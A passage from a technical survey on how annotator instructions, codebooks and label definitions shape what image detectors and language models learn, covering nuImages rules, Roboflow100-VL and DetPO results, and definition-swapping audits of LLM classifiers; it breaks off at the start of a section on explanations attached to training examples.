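Researchers usually tune a method on validation images. In the standard Waterbirds validation set, 467 landbirds appear on land and 466 on water, and 133 waterbirds appear on each background. A classifier that uses only the background therefore gets about half of the images wrong. Choosing settings by accuracy on this set favours classifiers that use the bird, as intended, even if nobody has labeled the backgrounds.

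Petryk and colleagues chose the learning rates and λ for GALS in this way on the 95% version of the dataset and reused them on the 100% version, so the result on fully confounded data did not depend on the phrase alone. They tuned the plain network on the same validation set, and it still scored 22 points lower, so the validation images cannot explain the whole gap. However, GALS had more settings to tune.

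Yang and colleagues relied on validation data more directly. They stopped training each model when its worst-group accuracy on the validation set was highest, which requires a background label for every validation image. They did the same for the baselines, which may be one reason fine-tuning with CLIP's usual loss did so well. Chuang and colleagues had only λ to choose. They chose 1,000 after seeing that larger values helped, but ResNet-50's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was already 71.8% with λ at 200, so this choice explains little of the improvement from 39.6% to 74.0%.

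A stricter test would tune each method on images with the same mix of backgrounds as the training set. If the data were fully confounded, a classifier that used only the background would score 100% on the validation set, so tuning could not favour the intended rule. Any remaining advantage on the conflict cases would have to come from the words and the model's pretraining.

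## Annotator instructions for images, given to people and to models

The phrases used to debias a classifier name a bird or a background, but they don't specify which species count as waterbirds or where in the picture the bird ends. Anyone who pays people to label images has to answer such questions in the annotator instructions, which usually combine text with example pictures.

### What a class name leaves out

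One of the few public examples comes from nuImages, a collection of 93,000 street photographs for training object detectors. Its makers describe it in *nuScenes Revisited* (Fong, Liong and colleagues, 2025). A detector has to name each object's class and draw a box around it, so the instructions must specify which objects belong to a class and how far each object extends. The table compares a natural reading of four class names with the nuImages rules, which appear in *Revisiting Few-Shot Object Detection with Vision-Language Models* (Madan, Peri and colleagues, 2023) and *Thinking Like an Annotator* (Chang, Ferroni and colleagues, 2023).

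| Class name | Natural reading | Rule for nuImages |
|---|---|---|
| Truck | The whole vehicle | The cab only, because the trailer is a separate class |
| Bicycle | The bicycle | The bicycle and the person riding it |
| Barrier | Anything that blocks the way | Only barriers placed temporarily to redirect traffic or pedestrians, each in its own box |
| Construction vehicle | Any vehicle at work on a building site | Vehicles designed mainly for construction, so a truck hauling rocks is still a truck |

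A detector could locate a truck accurately and still be marked wrong if the annotators boxed only the cab. Suppose that, from the side, the cab is as tall as the trailer and takes up a quarter of the vehicle's length. A box around the whole vehicle shares only 25% of its area with the annotated cab, and the usual scoring rules require an overlap of at least 50%. The result would count as one false truck and one missed truck, even though the only mistake was to box the whole vehicle, which is what "truck" means in everyday use.

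Some rules are pure convention. In nuScenes, the three-dimensional dataset that nuImages extends, the front of every barrier is the longer side facing the main road, which nobody could work out from the word "barrier". Fong and colleagues corrected barrier labels that broke this rule.

Instructions also contain pictures. According to Chang and colleagues, these typically show ordinary members of a class and rarer ones, such as a three-wheeled motorcycle, from several angles and distances. The nuImages instructions add warnings in red about what not to label, such as a permanently installed barrier. Exclusions like this are a large part of how instructions distinguish between candidate rules. A rule that covers all barriers and a rule that covers only temporary ones both include a row of plastic blocks around a hole in the road, and they differ only on cases such as a permanent concrete wall.

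### Why few instructions are public

Chang and colleagues tried to obtain the annotator instructions for three standard image datasets (COCO, ADE20K and OpenImages) and failed each time. They suggest legal concerns, privacy concerns and unwillingness to publish as reasons. Instructions also take a lot of work to produce. The people in charge of a dataset write a first version, annotators find cases it doesn't cover, and the answers go into the next version. After many rounds, the document may be as valuable as the labels.

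Outsourcing annotation hides more of the process. Fong and colleagues report that labeling companies usually don't reveal how they check quality, and that Scale AI put the nuScenes labels through several rounds of undocumented checks. However, *nuScenes* (2020) states that its annotation instructions are available online. *Mixed Signals* (2025), a paper on a driving dataset built from laser scans, also includes its instructions to annotators.

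Without the instructions, outsiders can't always tell whether annotators made a mistake or followed a rule. Chang and colleagues mention a dataset whose annotators were told not to label vehicles outside the drivable area, so a missing box around a parked car could be correct. Outsiders also can't collect a new test set under the same rules. Researchers did this for ImageNet by reusing its original instructions.

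### Reconstructing instructions from labels

Chang and colleagues try to recover missing instructions from the labeled data. Their method, Proxy Dataset Curator, selects up to four pairs for each class instead of writing prose. Each pair consists of a picture of an object and a short phrase such as "a photo of a dog".

The method first cuts every photograph into grids of 1, 9, 25, 49 and 81 pieces, 165 in all, and encodes each piece with CLIP. A candidate pair combines a labeled picture of the class with a word from a list of names and synonyms. The method scales the two vectors to length 1, adds them, and uses the sum to search the training photographs:

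score(photograph) = max over its pieces x of cos(v + t, x)

where v is the vector of the picture and t that of the phrase. It keeps the pair that ranks the photographs best, then adds whichever pair improves the ranking most, and stops at four pairs or when nothing helps.

The measure of a good ranking is average precision, which is also the basis for scoring object detectors. Precision is the share of returned items that are correct, and recall is the share of all correct items that the search has found so far. Average precision combines them:

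AP = ∫₀¹ p(r) dr

Here p(r) is the highest precision the list reaches while finding at least a fraction r of the correct items. Suppose two photographs contain a bicycle and a search returns both, along with one wrong photograph. The average precision is 100% if the wrong one comes last, 83% if it comes second and 67% if it comes first. Mean average precision is the mean of the average precisions for all classes, and researchers usually report it out of 100.

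On nuImages photographs the method had not used, the reconstructed pairs scored 15.44. The names and synonyms from the original instructions scored 8.77, and the original pictures with their words scored 3.08. The scores are low partly because each search returned only 1,000 photographs. About 11,300 photographs in each test portion contain a car, so even a perfect search would score 8.8 on cars, and the reconstructed pairs reached that score. On COCO, the pairs scored 54.9 and the class names alone scored 42.0.

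This doesn't mean the reconstruction is better than the original document. The test measures how well words and pictures work as search terms for CLIP, and the method chose its pairs for that purpose. The original pictures were meant for people. The comparison also reduced the original text to a list of names, leaving out its definitions and exclusions.

The reconstruction contains no exclusions either, because the method doesn't produce negative examples. An annotator would not know from a few pictures of temporary barriers to leave permanent ones out. The reconstruction did help explain "pushable-pullable object", a class name few people would understand. Most of the selected pictures show garbage bins, although the method paired one bin with the words "wheel barrow".

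Chang and colleagues also showed nine people two sets of pictures for each of 23 classes and asked which would guide them better. The participants chose the reconstructed set 44% of the time, which suggests that the two sets are nearly interchangeable. Both sets appeared under the original written description, so the comparison did not test whether people could do without the text.

### How instructions shape the labels

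Instructions determine what the labels mean, and so what a model can learn from them. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2022) distinguish prescriptive from descriptive guidelines. Under prescriptive guidelines, annotators should apply a single reading even if they disagree with it, whereas under descriptive guidelines they use their own judgement, so that the data record how people differ.

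The nuImages instructions are prescriptive, so an annotator who thinks a cyclist is not part of a bicycle still has to include the cyclist in the box. If two annotators draw different boxes, one of them has misread the rule or the rule has a gap, and the people in charge can fix either problem. A project that asks whether a comment is offensive may want descriptive guidelines instead. Disagreement is then part of the result, and a majority vote would discard it.

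The distinction matters for intended generalization because only prescriptive guidelines give a model a single rule to follow on new cases. If designers want one rule but write vague guidelines, they will get labels that mix their own rule with the annotators' various readings of the guidelines. Collecting more of these labels would show the mixture more exactly, but it wouldn't identify the rule.

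Even clear instructions can introduce a spurious feature through their examples. In *Don't Blame the Annotator* (2022), Parmar, Mishra and colleagues examined 14 datasets for testing language understanding. The examples in the instructions often shared a pattern, and the crowd workers who wrote the data reproduced it. If the instructions for writing reading-comprehension questions give three examples that all begin with "How many", workers may write mostly counting questions, and a model could do well by learning to count things in a passage.

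Test questions usually come from workers who saw the same instructions, so the test contains the pattern too. Parmar and colleagues found that this inflates scores, and that models struggle with questions that don't fit the pattern. Image annotators normally label pictures that someone else collected, so they have fewer chances to pass on a pattern. Sample pictures could still influence which objects they notice.

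### Synonyms for a detector

If annotator instructions can teach people an unusual definition of "truck", they might also teach it to a model. Madan and colleagues tested a small part of this idea on nuImages. Their main detector was Detic, which finds regions that may contain objects and compares each one with CLIP's vectors for the class names. They took synonyms from the annotator instructions, such as "lorry" for "truck", and averaged the vectors of all the names for each class.

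Mean average precision works for a detector as it does for a search, except that the ranked items are boxes, ordered by the detector's confidence. A box is correct if it has the right class and overlaps enough with a box that an annotator drew. The standard protocol repeats the calculation for ten minimum overlaps from 50% to 95% and averages the results. The table shows Detic's scores on 18 nuImages classes. In every row except the first, the researchers also fine-tuned the detector on labeled examples.

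| Labeled examples per class | Class names | Class names and synonyms |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.40 | 14.92 |
| 5 | 16.58 | 16.96 |
| 10 | 17.24 | 17.71 |
| 30 | 18.64 | 18.67 |

The synonyms added about half a point without examples and almost nothing with 30 examples. These gains may be slightly overstated, because the researchers selected the synonyms that performed best. The score of another detector, GLIP, rose from 17.01 to 17.15.

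The experiment is weak evidence of what the full instructions could do, because the detector never received most of the rules. "Bicycle" and "trailer" had no synonyms, so Detic had no instruction to include the rider. The synonyms for "truck" included "semi-tractor", which means the cab, but it was averaged with "truck", "pick-up" and "lorry". The synonyms for "barrier" included "fence", "bollard" and "guard rail", which are usually permanent and would therefore break the written rule. Madan and colleagues acknowledge that they used only nouns as text.

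Pictures helped more in the same study. MQ-GLIP, a version of GLIP that also accepts example pictures, scored 17.01 with class names, 14.07 with pictures and 21.42 with both. Adding descriptions that GPT-4o had written from the examples raised the combined score by 0.61 points, to 22.03. The score for "pushable-pullable" rose from 3.6 to 15.3, and the score for "barrier" from 11.6 to 15.3. Those two classes alone would have raised the average by almost 0.9 points, so the other classes must have lost a little overall.

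### Full instructions for 100 datasets

Robicheaux, Popov and colleagues (2025) gave models the full annotator instructions. Their benchmark, *Roboflow100-VL*, combines 100 object detection datasets from a public sharing site, with 564 classes in areas such as aerial photography, medicine and sport. They looked for classes whose names alone don't make clear what to label, including acronyms, materials such as "soft plastic" and terms that depend on context, such as a "block" in volleyball.

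These datasets came without instructions, so GPT-4o drafted them from the class names, general information about each dataset and a few labeled pictures, modeling them on the nuImages document. People then checked and corrected the drafts. The instructions for "soft plastic" cover flexible, often transparent material such as bags and wrappers, and exclude pieces "smaller than a recognizable package" or mixed with other materials.

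The researchers tested two multimodal chat models, Gemini and Qwen, which output box coordinates as text. The prompt in the "instructions only" condition also listed the class names, before the instructions. The last column gives results with example pictures added, with up to ten labeled objects per class for Gemini and only three pictures for Qwen.

| Model | Class names | With instructions | With instructions and pictures |
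|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 5.4 | 7.4 | 7.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.3 | 6.1 | 9.2 |

Instructions helped Qwen in all seven subject areas and hurt Gemini in all seven. Chance is unlikely to explain this, since a small conventional detector's average over the 100 datasets varied by only about 0.2 points across ten training runs with different random seeds.

GroundingDINO, a specialised detector that accepts class names, scored 15.7 without examples. Fine-tuning it on ten examples per class raised this to 33.3. The 17.6-point gain is almost nine times Qwen's gain from the instructions, but it doesn't show that examples are inherently more informative than text. Gemini did worse with examples in its prompt than with class names alone. Fine-tuning changed GroundingDINO's weights, while the chat models had to apply the new information without training. A fairer comparison would also fine-tune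 a model to use instructions.

### Results with newer models

*DetPO* (Gare, Peri et al., 2026) ran a similar comparison on 20 of the 100 datasets, with both older and newer models.

| Model | Class names | With instructions | With instructions and pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 4.6 | 6.2 | 1.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 7.1 | 10.4 | 10.1 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 10.4 | 11.4 | 7.0 |
| Qwen3-VL 30B | 10.7 | 11.9 | 9.8 |
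| Gemini 3 Pro | 21.9 | 23.0 | 23.9 |

Instructions raised the scores of all five models by 1.0 to 3.3 points. On the same 20 datasets, Robicheaux and colleagues had found that instructions lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 15.5 to 6.8. So newer models seem to handle the added text better, though the two studies didn't use identical procedures. Qwen2.5-VL 72B scored 5.0 with class names in the earlier study and 7.1 in the later one, so some of the improvement may come from better prompts.

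The gains from instructions are still small. With class names alone, Gemini 3 Pro beat its predecessor by 6.4 points, about six times what it gained from the instructions. It also beat every specialised detector that Gare and colleagues tested without fine-tuning, the best of which scored 17.2. But it scored well below the fine-tuned GroundingDINO (33.3 on these 20 datasets too) and the winner of a 2025 competition (50.1).

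These scores all come from ordinary test pictures rather than conflict tests. They average over all the objects in the pictures, and most of those objects probably fit any reasonable reading of the class name. A model could therefore follow every exclusion and gain very little, or ignore them all and still gain a point because the description helped it recognise typical objects. To find out whether the text determines which reading of the class a model follows, researchers would need to score the disputed cases separately, for example by counting how often a detector boxes permanent barriers with and without the sentence that excludes them.

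### Why instructions help so little

Robicheaux and colleagues blame rigid prompt formats. Chat models learn detection from short, standard requests, and a long document after such a request looks unlike anything in that training. In their own tests, asking for one class at a time instead of all classes together raised Qwen's score from 5.4 to 7.6 and lowered Gemini's from 13.3 to 8.6. The two requests mean the same thing, yet the change in format affected Qwen about as much as the instructions did.

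Sensitivity to format makes this explanation plausible but doesn't establish that format caused Gemini's loss. One could test it by adding instructions of the same length from an unrelated dataset, such as a page about dental X-rays attached to a request for sheep. If Gemini did just as badly, the length or format of the text would be the likely cause. If it did better, something in the content of the real instructions must have hurt its performance.

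The content of the descriptions is a plausible cause. GPT-4o often wrote them from the class names without using the example pictures, and some were correct but vague. Such text would add little for a chat model that can already interpret the class names, which could explain a small gain but not a large loss.

The instructions could lower a model's score if they contradict the labels. Annotators normally follow instructions written before they start, but GPT-4o wrote these after the labeling was finished. If annotators had boxed small scraps of soft plastic, a model that obeyed the rule against labeling them would lose points. The researchers checked the text against the example pictures, but ten labeled objects can't show every rule the annotators used. They also caution that their instructions may be less detailed than real ones. Still, the instructions helped Qwen in the original study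 and all five models in the later one, so errors in the text probably don't account for most of Gemini's loss.

The chat models also often gave no confidence score for a box, and the researchers then set it to 1.0. Average precision depends on how the boxes are ranked by confidence, so a model loses points if it can't mark its doubtful guesses. This lowers the average precision of chat models relative to specialised detectors. Confidence scores were missing both with and without instructions, so this problem alone can't explain why Gemini did worse with them. It could have widened the gap if the longer prompt led Gemini to draw more wrong boxes. Gare and colleagues found that asking for a confidence score with each box improved accuracy.

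The rigid-format explanation fits the evidence best, particularly since a newer Gemini model no longer loses accuracy. All three problems probably lower the scores to some extent, and the experiments don't separate their effects.

### Revising the text after mistakes

Human annotators rarely learn a difficult class from one reading of a document. They make mistakes, ask questions and receive a clearer rule. Gare and colleagues automate something similar with DetPO (Detection Prompt Optimization). A chat model writes a description of each class from a few labeled pictures, then uses it to detect objects in the same pictures. The researchers show the model its worst errors next to a correct example, and the model has to widen the description if it missed an object or narrow it if it boxed something wrongly. After several rounds, they keep the version that works best on a small validation set.

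In one example, the first description of a sports action mentioned a black jersey. The model then missed a player performing the action in different clothes, so the revision removed the mention of the jersey. After a false detection, the revision also added a requirement that the player be "actively jumping". The final descriptions for volleyball distinguish a serve, which happens behind the service line, from an attack at the net.

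The jersey is a spurious feature that got into the description because the description came from examples. If every example had shown a black jersey, no error in those pictures would have exposed the feature, and the written rule would have been as confounded as the data. Someone who knows the game could have removed the jersey from the description immediately. A text can add information about the intended rule only if its writer knows something the examples don't show.

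With these descriptions, Qwen3-VL 30B rose from 11.9 to 21.6 on the 20 datasets and Gemini 3 Pro from 23.8 to 26.4. Part of the gain comes from better confidence scores. After detection, the researchers drew each box on the picture, asked a model whether it contained an instance of the class, and used

confidence = p(Yes) / (p(Yes) + p(No))

Gemini scored 25.6 with GEPA, an existing method that revises prompts using numerical scores but not the mistakes themselves, so showing Gemini the mistakes added at most 0.8 points. Qwen scored only 13.0 with GEPA.

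*Modeling Collaborator* (Toubal, Avinash and colleagues, 2024) has the user help define concepts that depend on their own judgement, such as "gourmet tuna", where somebody has to decide whether a tuna sandwich from a good restaurant counts. The user describes the concept and refines the definition in conversation with a language model. Language and vision models then apply the definition to a large set of pictures, and their labels train a small classifier.

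This reduced the user's work from labeling about 2,000 pictures to labeling 100 and answering some questions. Across 15 subjective concepts, the resulting classifiers outperformed both those from an earlier method that relied on the user's labels and CLIP with class names. The task is easier than detection in one respect, because each picture needs only a yes or a no and nobody has to mark an object's boundaries. The user can also decide doubtful cases that the first definition didn't cover, which isn't possible with instructions written in advance. But the user supplies 100 labels as well as the definition, so the comparison doesn't show how much the text contributed by itself. Studies of text labeling have measured that more directly by giving a model different versions of the same guidelines.

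## Annotation guidelines given to language models

Several labeled text datasets come with the guidelines their annotators used, unlike the image datasets whose instructions Chang and colleagues could not obtain. Researchers can therefore give a language model the same guidelines and test whether they raise its agreement with human labels, and whether it applies the definitions in them. High agreement doesn't show that the model applies the definitions, because it can often reach the same label from the category's name alone.

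### Two definitions of a protest

Social scientists call their annotator instructions codebooks, and two codebooks can define the same word differently. Halterman and Keith (2024), in *Codebook LLMs*, give "protest" as an example. The Crowd Counting Consortium, which records protest events in the United States, includes rallies in support of a person or issue, while CAMEO, a scheme for coding political events, excludes gatherings in support of a person or policy.

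Suppose a model receives the CAMEO definition and reports of 1,000 gatherings, 950 opposing something and 50 supporting something. If it ignores the definition and calls every gathering a protest, it is right 95% of the time, the same score the background-only classifier got on the Waterbirds training images. Under the Consortium's definition, the same answers would score 100%. Only the 50 supportive gatherings can show whether the model uses the definition it receives, because only their correct labels differ between the two definitions.

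### Agreement with and without guidelines

GoLLIE, a 2023 model for information extraction (finding things such as names and events in text), learned to use guidelines through fine-tuning. Its developers wrote each category as a Python class with the definition in a comment, and trained a code-writing language model to fill in the classes from a passage. During training, they replaced category names with placeholders so the model had to get the meaning from the definition. They found that guidelines improved extraction on datasets the model had not trained on.

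Later studies gave guidelines to general-purpose models without fine-tuning them. They usually report F1, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Kim, Islamaj and colleagues (2025), in *Repurposing Annotation Guidelines to Instruct LLM Annotators*, asked GPT-4o to mark disease names in medical abstracts and sort them into four categories. A mark counted only if it covered exactly the right words and had the right category. Adding the human guidelines to the prompt raised F1 from 0.36 to 0.46. Precision rose from 0.38 to 0.57 but recall only from 0.35 to 0.39, so the guidelines mainly helped GPT-4o avoid wrong marks. The score reached 0.58 after a human expert revised the guidelines based on the model's mistakes.

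Some of the remaining errors involved conventions that a reader would be unlikely to guess. The original annotators used two medical databases to decide what counted as a disease. One lists "tumor" as a synonym for a disease and abbreviates myotonic dystrophy as "DM", where GPT-4o expected "MD".

*Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation* (Kim, Kim and Aizawa, 2026) repeated the comparison with newer models on three collections of medical abstracts. Each cell gives F1 without guidelines, then with them.

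| Collection | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| NCBI Disease (four categories of disease name) | 0.46, 0.73 | 0.40, 0.63 | 0.31, 0.55 |
| BC5CDR (chemicals and diseases) | 0.80, 0.85 | 0.68, 0.76 | 0.58, 0.64 |
| BioRED (several types of biomedical entity) | 0.74, 0.76 | 0.61, 0.67 | 0.45, 0.53 |

Guidelines helped in all nine cases, with gains ranging from 0.02 to 0.27. The gain was largest on NCBI Disease, probably because its categories follow conventions that aren't clear from their names. A model that knows what a chemical is can do fairly well on BC5CDR without guidelines.

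When models had the guidelines, reasoning also raised their scores in all nine cases, by 0.01 to 0.26. For GPT-5 and Gemini, the "non-reasoning" version was the same model set to reason less, so only DeepSeek's result compares reasoning with no reasoning. Reasoning helped somewhat without guidelines too, so better use of the guidelines explains only part of the gain. The researchers then had each model revise the guidelines after comparing its labels with human ones on ten abstracts, which raised scores by another 0.01 to 0.03.

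Label definitions raise agreement on some tasks and lower it on others. *Do LLMs Adhere to Label Definitions?* (Mohammadi, Vedula et al., 2025) tested GPT-4 and three smaller models, scoring them on a scale where 0 is random and 1 is perfect. On natural language inference, expert definitions lowered all four scores, GPT-4's from 0.86 to 0.80 and Mistral-7B's from 0.57 to 0.32. On hate speech, they raised all four, GPT-4's from 0.33 to 0.36 and Mistral-7B's from 0.01 to 0.12. Inference is a standard task with familiar labels, whereas people disagree about where "offensive" ends and "hate speech" begins.

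More detailed instructions helped language models classify political events in one study. In *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough*, He, Brandt and colleagues (2026) asked four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters to classify what one party in a news report did to another. The codebook has 15 categories, some separated by fine distinctions. An activist's hunger strike is labeled THREATEN when he announces it, PROTEST when he carries it out, and YIELD when he ends it after negotiations. Average F1, with every category weighted equally, was 0.457 with category names alone, 0.574 with short definitions, and 0.633 with added examples and rules for difficult cases. When the researchers scored only whether the models distinguished cooperation from conflict, the full codebook raised F1 from 0.893 to just 0.914.

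Even so, reversing the order of the entries in the full codebook changed 21.2% of the models' answers on a sample of 312 cases. This change would not be noticeable from accuracy alone, which only rose from 0.619 to 0.625 because the new errors and new correct answers almost cancelled out.

### The definition-swapping audit

In *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026) built a test for codebooks by reassigning definitions among labels, so that the label names conflict with the definitions.

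A codebook has labels ℓ₁, …, ℓ_J, each with its own definition. The researchers shuffle the labels so that definition j appears under ℓ_π(j), where π(j) ≠ j for every j. The answer for a text that human annotators put in category j is then ℓ_π(j) under the shuffled codebook and ℓ_j under the original. For example, the definition of a riot might appear under the label ASSASSINATION. Given a report of a riot, a model that follows the definition answers ASSASSINATION, and one that relies on the usual meaning of the label names answers RIOT.

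They applied ten such rearrangements to 1,000 documents from each of three collections. The only labeled examples in the prompt were those in the codebook entries. The table shows the results for Mistral-7B. The last column shows the share that would match the definition if the model picked labels at random.

| Documents | Followed the definition | Kept the original label | Another label | Invalid answer | Random match with the definition |
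|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US protest reports (8 labels) | 10.75% | 55.80% | 32.35% | 1.10% | 12.5% |
| Political violence in Pakistan (12 labels) | 12.87% | 20.93% | 65.34% | 0.86% | 8.3% |
| Party manifestos (49 labels) | 3.24% | 30.25% | 57.94% | 8.57% | 2.0% |

On protests and manifestos, Mistral-7B kept the original label far more often than it followed the definition. Its agreement with the reassigned definitions was close to chance.

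The swapped definitions still affected the model's answers, moving many of them away from the original label, though not to the new one. With the codebook intact, the model's F1 on the violence reports was about 0.55, but after the swap it kept the original label only 21% of the time. The comparison is rough because these are different measures, but the drop is large.

### What fine-tuning and labeled examples change

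Mishra and colleagues then fine-tuned two models on thousands of human-labeled documents from each collection and repeated the audit. Fine-tuning improved ordinary accuracy for both models on all three collections. The table shows the change in audit results, in percentage points.

| Documents | Mistral-7B, followed definition | Mistral-7B, kept original | Llama-3.1-8B, followed definition | Llama-3.1-8B, kept original |
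|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protests | −3.92 | +10.81 | −2.97 | +9.93 |
| Violence | −0.18 | +29.44 | +1.15 | +18.96 |
| Manifestos | −0.12 | +7.78 | +1.96 | +4.63 |

Agreement with the original labels rose in every pair. Agreement with the definitions rose reliably only for Llama on manifestos, and even there it rose less than agreement with the original labels. This happened because the original label was correct in every training document, so a model could reduce its loss without using the definitions. GoLLIE's placeholders were meant to prevent this shortcut.

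Labeled examples in the prompt had a similar effect. For each document, the researchers retrieved the 8 to 20 most similar training examples, depending on the collection. With the original codebook, adding these examples raised Mistral-7B's F1 from 0.548 to 0.774 on violence and from 0.404 to 0.551 on manifestos. But choosing the most common label among the retrieved examples, without a language model, scored 0.760 and 0.515. Most of the improvement therefore came from the labels of the retrieved examples, not from better use of the codebook.

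The researchers also swapped two labels, such as ASSASSINATION and TERRORISM, on the retrieved examples without changing the texts. When Llama-3.3-70B had given a document one of the two labels, the swap made it choose the other 89% of the time on violence, 69% on protests and 71% on manifestos. Adding the original codebook reduced these figures to 79%, 20% and 9%, so it largely protected this model from misleading examples on manifestos but made little difference on violence.

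In the last set of tests, the definitions of two labels were swapped, and the examples either kept their old labels or were relabeled to match the new definitions. The table gives F1 measured against the new definitions.

| Documents | Mistral-7B, old example labels | Mistral-7B, matching labels | Llama-3.3-70B, old example labels | Llama-3.3-70B, matching labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protests | 0.221 | 0.567 | 0.279 | 0.597 |
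| Violence | 0.370 | 0.739 | 0.392 | 0.793 |
| Manifestos | 0.415 | 0.529 | 0.433 | 0.563 |

The models came much closer to the new mapping when the examples matched the definitions. But the examples also contain that mapping, so a model could score well by copying from them. Whether or not the models copied, if a codebook is revised and its examples keep their old labels, those examples will pull the model back towards the old definitions.

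### Would a careful reader pass?

An annotator who found the definition of a riot under the heading "assassination" would probably suspect a mistake and go by the heading. A model might do the same, and the audit would then penalise a sensible guess about what the writer meant. GPT-4 seems to have detected such contradictions, since it declined to answer when Mohammadi and colleagues gave it plainly incorrect definitions of the inference labels. Mistral-7B almost always gave a valid label on the protest and violence reports, but it could have gone by the heading without saying so.

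Neutral names remove the contradiction, since a name like "LABEL_3" doesn't conflict with the definition of a riot. Mishra and colleagues tested such names in prompts that swapped two definitions but kept the old mapping in the examples. On protests, F1 against the new mapping rose from 0.221 to 0.480 for Mistral-7B and from 0.279 to 0.454 for Llama-3.3-70B. On violence, it rose by only about 0.03 for each model. Familiar names were a large part of the problem on protests, while the old examples probably mattered more on violence.

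He and colleagues also replaced names with placeholders, without adding contradictory examples. With short definitions, the models had an average F1 of 0.566, compared with an accuracy of 0.612 with the real names. With labeled examples and no definitions, they scored 0.152. Small models can evidently classify fairly well from definitions when the names carry no information. Their poor results in the swapping tests are therefore more likely due to often following the familiar name when it conflicts with the definition than to failing to understand the text.

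He and colleagues also ran a swapping test, with F1 between 0.064 and 0.191. That result is harder to interpret because the swapped prompts still contained instructions such as to code a protest that makes a request as PROTEST, along with sample answers using the old names. They point out that a model could have failed because of this remaining text.

### Larger models

The audit's main results come from models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, far behind the best models of late 2026. Mishra and colleagues also ran a smaller version, with 200 documents and one rearrangement, on Llama-3.3-70B. It followed the definition in 24.5% of the protest reports, 24.5% of the violence reports and none of the manifesto sentences, and kept the original label in 57.0%, 45.0% and 49.5%, respectively. On the same documents, Mistral-7B followed the definition in 16.5%, 6.0% and 3.0%. The larger model followed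 the definition more often than Mistral-7B on two collections, but it still kept the original label more often than it followed the definition on all three.

In *Can Large Language Models Follow Concept Annotation Guidelines?* (2023), Fonseca and Cohen also found a difference between models when they replaced a growing number of definitions with counterfactual ones. GPT-3.5's performance fell as the number rose, with a correlation of −0.73, compared with −0.10 for LLaMA-2-7B. GPT-3.5 was more responsive to the text, though it followed some changes, such as relabeling a paper's results as its conclusion, much less often than others.

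Neither result can be assumed to hold for current frontier models, and there are reasons to expect them to do better. GPT-5 gained 0.27 from the NCBI Disease guidelines, which would be hard to explain if it had not used their content. The largest Qwen3.5 model that Farajidizaji and Raina tested usually followed instructions that reversed a familiar task. But this evidence is indirect, because neither of these studies tested a new definition that conflicts with a label's familiar meaning.

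### Moving a boundary

Swapping labels does not change the categories. When researchers revise a codebook, they more often move the boundary of a category, for example by deciding that supportive rallies no longer count as protests. A model might handle one kind of change well and the other badly.

In a closer test of whether models follow a moved label boundary, Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, gave nine models definitions of toxic language borrowed from other datasets. The narrow definitions required an attack on a group such as a race or religion, while the broad ones covered any disruptive behaviour in a game. The models applied the label too rarely with the two narrowest definitions, by 7 and 12 percentage points, and too often with the two broadest, by 9 and 13 points. They moved in the direction the text required, which one might not have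 expected from the audit's low figures.

A change in the overall rate does not by itself show that a model applied the definition it was given. The model could respond to a strict-sounding definition by using the label less often, without changing its answers on the particular comments that the definition excludes. Agreement with human labels did not settle the question either, since one of the borrowed definitions produced slightly higher accuracy (82.6%) than the correct one (82.0%). The models' stated confidence stayed between 85% and 91% whichever definition they received.

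Casanova and colleagues found that adding definitions, examples and automatic prompt improvement corrected only 34.8% of the errors language models made when given the task name alone. For errors made with more than 90% confidence, the figure was 20.8%.

Halterman and Keith tested individual exclusions more directly. They added a codebook note that a category does not apply if the document discusses an elephant, and added "And we also support elephants" to the document. A model should reject the label only when both the note and the elephant are present. To pass, it had to answer correctly in all four combinations of the two being present or absent. Mistral-7B and Llama-8B did poorly. A model might again take such an absurd rule for a mistake, but Halterman and Keith also found a natural case. Mistral-7B chose WELFARE_POSITIVE for a manifesto sentence about spending on schools, although that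 label "excludes education" according to its codebook entry.

### Practical checks

It helps to check that a codebook can be read only one way before testing a model on it. *When F1 Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a contradiction in the codebook for violence in Pakistan, which Mishra and colleagues also used. The codebook defines an assassination as requiring deliberate targeting, but a clarification extends the label to any body found with bullet wounds or marks of torture, so a model cannot satisfy both. Halterman and Keith argue in *What is a protest anyway?* (2025) that a more accurate model would not fix an incomplete codebook either, because its labels would be less variable but have the same bias.

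The next check is to replace the category names with neutral ones and measure how much performance drops. The replacement has to cover cross-references and sample answers too, or the test will have the same flaw as the swapped prompts of He and colleagues. The definitions have to stay, because a neutral name has no meaning without them. *Label-Wording Augmentation in a Typed-Decision Encoder* (Beskorovainyi, 2026) shows how much names alone can contribute. A small Russian-language classifier chose among five options for 1,000 requests, with no definitions. It was right 95.7% of the time with the English names it had seen in training, 63.3% with jargon derived from English and 26.5% with opaque codes, where chance was 20%. Training a later version on more varied wordings raised accuracy on jargon to 85.5%, but accuracy on codes barely changed, at 27.0%.

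A small drop with neutral names suggests that the model can work from the definitions. It doesn't show that the model will follow them when the real names return, as they must in most projects. Testing that requires cases where the correct answer depends on the definition. In the protest example, a researcher would collect the 50 supportive gatherings and run each one twice, once with the CAMEO definition and once with the Consortium's. The correct answer differs between the two runs, so a model that ignored the definition could not average above 50%. These 50 cases are more informative than the other 950, and because people use both definitions in practice, neither should look like a mistake.

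Reversing the order of the entries takes even less work because it needs no human labels. Any answer that changes depended on something other than the rules. Whenever a definition changes, the examples in the prompt and the fine-tuning data have to change with it. Otherwise the old rule stays in the system, supported by thousands of labeled documents and contradicted by only one revised paragraph.

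## Explanations and instructions attached to training examples

A codebook is in the prompt every time a model labels a document, so its definitions compete directly with what the model learned from examples. Text can also be attached to examples only during training, in which case it affects later behaviour only through the model's weights. Researchers have tried this with explanations and inoculation prompts. An explanation names the feature that made an answer right, and the model learns to predict the explanation along with the answer. An inoculation prompt is an instruction to show an unwanted behaviour that the training answers already contain, and is meant to teach the model to show that behaviour only on request.

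### Choosing the odd one out

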